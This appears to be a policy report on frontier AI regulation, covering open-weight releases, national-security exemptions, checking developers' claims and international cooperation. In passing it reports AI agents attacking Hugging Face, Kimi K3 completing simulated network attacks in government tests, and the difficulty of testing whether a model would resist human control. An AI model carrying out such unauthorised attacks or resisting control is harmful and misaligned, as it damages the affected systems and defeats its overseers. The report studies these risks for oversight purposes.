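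Other tests also suggest that open models are catching up. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British institute AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks and simulated networks, and found that the gap between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models, but the finding is AISI's.

### The case for openness

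Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used them to fend off the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A company under attack can run such a model on its own machines, without sending sensitive records to a supplier.

Open-weight models also give countries a fallback if they might lose access to foreign services. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend keeping such models in reserve, and find that they are more capable and carry more political risk than people commonly assume. The leading open models now come from Chinese companies, so relying on them may worry governments that also distrust Washington.

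Openness helps regulators in another way. A testing institute in Nairobi with enough hardware can examine K3 for as long as it likes without permission from Moonshot or any government, which it cannot do with a closed model.

The weight these benefits deserve depends on the danger. Woodward and Rogoyski observe that known AI-run attacks have mostly exploited old weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched software, which every country can fix at home. The case for openness is much weaker for a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, because defenders would gain less from having the same model and nobody could withdraw it after the first attack.

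A waiting period before the weights are published could preserve most of the benefits. The developer would first offer the model as a controlled service, giving independent testers several weeks to look for dangers. K3's staged release gave the two institutes time to publish their results before the date Moonshot had promised for the weights, but the institutes had no power to delay publication. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

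### Defence and intelligence

The main AI laws largely exempt national security uses. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private contractor. But if an army lends its system to the police for ordinary criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the Act could not have given the Commission much more power in this area.

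This exclusion covers systems, while the duties for frontier developers concern models. A developer that sells the same model to the public and to the French army must therefore still meet its duties for that model. It is less clear whether the duties apply to a version trained only for an army, perhaps without the usual refusals. The Act does not mention this case, but the Commission would have trouble arguing that the developer had placed such a model on the ordinary market.

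SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so developers need not plan for harm that such activity might cause. SB 53 also lets developers redact their published documents to protect national security. South Korea's AI Basic Act excludes AI developed and used only for defence or national security. China's rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to systems that the army uses only internally.

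Suppose a developer gives an intelligence agency a model without cyber safeguards, and the agency runs it on a classified network. If the agency uses it to break into a foreign ministry, the ministry may never learn which model was involved. None of these laws would require anyone to tell the ministry, and civilian regulators would probably not see the test results.

Some law still applies to such uses. The laws of war apply to an attack whether a person or a program picks the target, and the US Defense Department has its own directive on autonomous weapons. But the government is mostly supervising itself. A supplier's contract can add limits, though Anthropic lost the government's business because it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses.

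The conflict of interest can also affect civilian rules. The US National Security Agency, which runs the classified test for pre-release government review, conducts cyber operations against foreign targets, so it has good reason to want a powerful hacking model for itself. This is another argument for having someone else check its standard.

Some secrecy is understandable, since no government will let a foreign inspector examine its weapons, and publishing military test results could help an enemy. Legislators can still limit the exclusion to a specific military use, rather than exempting everything the supplier does with the same model.

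### Checking what developers say

Regulators depend heavily on what developers tell them about training compute, tests and safeguards. Some of these claims are much easier to check than others.

| Developer's claim | How an outsider could check it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model took a certain amount of compute | Compare the figure with chip records, cloud bills and electricity use | The records may not show which model used the chips |
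| The model failed a test for dangerous abilities | Repeat the test on the same version | The company may since have changed the model |
| The safeguards on a public model work | Try to get past them | A failed attempt does not prove that nobody else could succeed |
| Staff use a model safely inside the company | Inspect logs and permissions, and interview employees | The inspector needs the right to enter |

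Compute is probably the best place to start, because a large training run uses a lot of chips and electricity, and other companies have records of both. To hide a run, a developer would need its cloud provider's cooperation or its own data centre.

Tests are harder to verify. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) compares general-purpose models with systems built for one task. An auditor can check a program that predicts loan defaults against loans whose outcome is known. A general-purpose model has no single task, so testers must decide what to measure, and different testers may get different results. The problem is smaller for specific dangers. The K3 assessment had clear targets, since a model either takes control of the browser or does not. A claim that a model will never resist human control is much harder to test.

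A regulator also needs to know that the model it tested is the one the company uses. The company could give the regulator a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. Special hardware could then confirm that the running model has the same fingerprint. Ansari warns that a dishonest company might interfere with this check or lie about which model it was running. The fingerprint would change every time the company trained the model further, so the regulator would need a rule for when to test again.

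Technical methods therefore work best alongside people who can ask questions on site. Kwon and Casper point out that the US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors at power plants, and that drug companies must submit their trial plans before they start testing. The closest equivalent in AI is the outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit, but the companies set the evaluators' terms. A law could give evaluators the right to choose what they inspect and to report to the regulator without the company's approval.

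The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department demand a developer's code, training data and weights, but the department would first have to know which developers to ask. New York's registration rule partly solves this problem at little expense. It will identify the companies but not their internal models, so it would be useful to also require companies to notify the regulator when their staff begin to rely on a substantially more capable internal model.

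The government of a host market could write the same duty into its own law, but it would need the developer's consent or the home government's help to send inspectors to the developer's site. The Commission can already demand the same access to a model that the company's employees have. If the developer never offers the model to customers, the Commission would probably first have to establish that the EU AI Act covers it despite Recital 97.

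## What cooperation between regulators can add

A regulator that wants to inspect a developer's offices in another country needs help from that country's government. Cooperation between regulators is largely a way to arrange this help in advance. The options range from joint tests, which commit governments to very little, to a treaty that provides for inspectors.

Cooperation could fix four failures of a single national regime. First, a foreign developer that stays out of a country's market has no sales there to lose and, as Ansari notes, isn't bound by its domestic rules. The developer's home government does have power over it. Second, evidence is often abroad, as Australia found when it had to rely on OpenAI's account of the Medicare breach. Third, because legal triggers differ, the same model or incident can create duties under EU law but none under California law. Fourth, governments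 avoid strict rules for fear that competitors elsewhere will get ahead. A shared rule reduces that fear, but only if the competitors' governments adopt it too.

### Shared testing

National testing institutes work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. According to the World Internet Conference, the network's members have tested models jointly, and in February 2026 the network published the practices they agree on for automated evaluations.

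Common testing methods matter because two competent institutes can test the same model and get very different results. An institute that allows one attempt at each hacking task will usually report a much lower success rate than one that allows ten and counts the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. A government that read only one of the reports could badly misjudge the danger.

The network has no legal power over developers. Its members depend on the access that companies or their own governments give them, and they can't delay a release, as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 illustrated. China was not among the founding members, so the network began without one of the two main home governments.

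### Exchanging incident reports

In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. It lists information that national reports could all include, and each country can adapt the list. If governments used it, an Australian official could compare a Californian report with a European one. But the framework does not require anyone to report incidents or share reports.

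Few governments have practised this kind of exchange. The World Internet Conference found that 7 of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for cross-border warnings and joint exercises. To qualify, a country must have joined a multinational exercise with an AI scenario since January 2024. It also needed either an agreement to share information about AI risks or a warning or guidance issued jointly with a foreign institution. By comparison, 14 countries had stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards work.

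The most important new arrangement is between the two main home governments. At a summit that ended on 25 September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for incidents, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). In the announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November" and China's State Council "in November". The quoted passages include neither a definition of an incident nor an opening date for the channel.

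The channel's usefulness will depend on what counts as an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the one in Australia would meet Triolo's description but probably not Chan's.

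Triolo adds that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. Congress has not yet done so, so the US government might have nothing to pass on unless a company or a state volunteered it. The channel also doesn't require either government to warn a third country.

In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China were still setting up the channel. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that he expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. At the start of December it was unclear whether the promised November exchange had happened.

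### Recognising audits and aligning thresholds

Under mutual recognition, one regulator accepts another's inspection instead of repeating it. The EU and the United States do this for most factories that make human medicines. For a frontier model, Japan might accept an audit from Illinois if the auditor met a standard that both had approved. The developer would save money, and Japan would get evidence that it might not be able to demand on its own.

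National accreditation bodies already have general arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, and some certificates cover how a company manages AI. Such a certificate shows that the company has suitable procedures, but not that a particular model is safe. No government is known to accept a foreign audit of a frontier model in place of its own. There are few audits to recognise, since neither the EU nor California requires an outside evaluation. The World Internet Conference suggests starting with joint evaluations and exploring mutual recognition later. This order makes sense because recognition without a common standard would encourage developers to look for the most lenient auditor.

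Governments have coordinated even less on thresholds. California and South Korea use the same figure, but no agreement requires them to keep it, and no international body can change their figure or the EU's lower one. A single figure would simplify compliance, but it could also weaken the law. If the EU adopted the higher threshold, every model between the two thresholds would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk. Regulators could keep their own thresholds and still get much of the benefit of a single figure by accepting the same compute estimate in the same format.

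### Joint investigations

In a joint investigation, regulators share evidence and divide the work, then usually decide separately under their own laws. The British and Australian privacy authorities investigated Clearview AI this way in 2020 and 2021. Cooperation helped them establish the facts, but Britain still had no Clearview assets to seize.

No comparable joint investigation of a frontier developer is publicly known. After the incidents of 2026, the European Commission, California's attorney general and an Australian parliamentary inquiry each questioned OpenAI separately. Laws on trade secrets and national security may prevent even willing regulators from sharing what they learn, as may a reporting law such as SB 53 that does not list foreign recipients.

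The World Internet Conference's November 2026 index also measures capacity for cross-border enforcement. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries, so seven at most, had relatively stable arrangements. A country qualified if it met three conditions:

- It had cooperated with another country on an AI investigation, enforcement or related information since January 2024.
- It had issued a ruling or decision about a foreign AI provider in the same period.
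- It had a way to handle cross-border complaints, or rules on market access or compliance for foreign AI services.

These conditions measure activity rather than success, so a country that met all of them might still be unable to make a foreign developer change a model. An order like Italy's against DeepSeek would meet the second condition even if the company ignored it. A country could also qualify without recognising any foreign certificate, because the index requires recognition only for its top grade. The index, which runs to 31 August 2026, would miss confidential help between agencies. Still, the low result is striking because the conditions are fairly easy to meet.

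### A treaty with verification

No treaty lets inspectors check frontier models or the data centres used to train them. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not set up an inspectorate. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose stated purposes include promoting safe and fair AI. The UN has a scientific panel that assesses evidence and a forum where governments discuss it, but neither can inspect AI laboratories.

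*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines a possible stronger system. It borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons. Each country would regulate its own developers, and an International AI Agency would check that the national rules met a common standard. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced chips.

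Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and whether anyone was using them for an undeclared training run. Belfield proposes a register that gives each chip an identity, followed by random audits. Auditors could also send a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that did not respond in time might be busy with an undeclared run, but the auditor would learn only that it was in use, not what it was computing.

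Such a system could fix all four failures, since it would cover developers wherever they sold their models and make it harder for a country to gain from weak rules. Belfield argues that it is feasible because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the items that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But he accepts that the case would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributed training reduced the need for large, visible concentrations of chips. The agreement would also give the countries that control chip production great power over everyone else, and China would be unlikely to accept that on American terms.

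### Who should verify and who should enforce

Even with a treaty, national governments would probably do most of the enforcement. Ansari also rated his 20 tools for governing models in use by how useful they would be in four settings, including regulation by one country and an agreement between several countries. The table counts the tools he rated as central to each of those two settings.

| Kind of tool | Tools rated | Central for one country's regulator | Central for an agreement between countries |
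|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Verification | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 5 | 1 |

A national regulator can order a company on its territory to limit a customer's requests or shut down a service. An international body usually has to ask a government to do it. Verification, however, depends on trust between countries. For example, a developer could attach a digital signature to the record of an agent's actions, so that any later change would be obvious. A regulator in Brazil could rely on that record only if it trusted whoever issued and checked the signatures. Several countries could set up an authority they all trusted to do this.

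Ansari assigned these ratings alone, and his second rater did not check them. The result also follows partly from how he defined the settings, which assumes that countries acting together could create shared authorities that do not yet exist. Two of the three central verification tools are also unfinished. Cloud companies do not yet offer customers hardware-based proof of which model answered a request, and tamper-proof evidence of test results is still at the research stage. The comparison is therefore a sensible plan for dividing the work, but weak evidence that international bodies could verify much today.

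### Canada's board and the EU's new push

On 22 September 2026, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, called on UN members to explore an international institution for AI. The institution would set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models crossed capability thresholds. The same day, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*).

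Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). He wants to base it on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis. That board monitors the financial system and recommends rules but cannot compel its members to adopt them.

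Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would also evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The Financial Stability Board does not examine individual banks, so copying its structure would not give the AI board access to models. Companies or their home governments would have to provide that access. On 3 December, Solomon said the need for the board had become more urgent but did not say whether it would go ahead, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

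The EU also renewed its push for a global agreement after the US elections in November. According to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report, the EU hopes that a weakened Trump and public anger at technology companies will make a deal easier. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said that working with Congress was an opportunity but would take time. Virkkunen is pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

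The election helps cooperation less than EU officials might hope. The president negotiates treaties for the United States, and ratification needs two-thirds of the Senate, which Democrats cannot reach alone. The new Congress could more realistically fund the American testing institute or add information-sharing to a reporting law, though Trump could veto either bill.

### Whether binding rules must wait for a crisis

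Sceptics think rivalry will prevent a binding agreement. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by VOA, said the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, so it has little reason to accept limits that would preserve the American lead, nor does the United States have much reason to give up that lead.

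Private companies hold the weights, logs and most test results, so a government may not be able to prove that it is keeping its side of an agreement. Even if the government had this evidence, sharing details of how a model breaks into networks could help a rival build a weapon.

On this view, governments will accept inspection only after a disaster. History offers some support, because Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. But the US-China channel suggests that smaller shocks can also lead to some cooperation, since the two governments agreed to it about two months after the Hugging Face attack became public.

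Belfield replies that early institutions create pressure to close loopholes, align standards and stop countries from taking advantage of one another. Anti-money-laundering rules are a good example. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989, issues recommendations. These are not a treaty, but countries write them into national law and assess one another's progress. Ansari notes that the system has developed over thirty years and now covers more than 200 jurisdictions. Countries that fall short risk being publicly listed, which makes foreign banks wary of them. An AI regime would need a similar incentive, such as access to chips or markets.

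But shared practice can also weaken. The first steps Belfield described in September 2024 included American reporting requirements that rested on an executive order, which Trump revoked four months later. A practice is harder to abandon once a legislature has made it law, and Australia will have a chance to do this in 2027. If its planned reporting law uses the OECD's common format and lets officials share reports abroad, other countries could copy those provisions without waiting for the United States and China to agree on a treaty.
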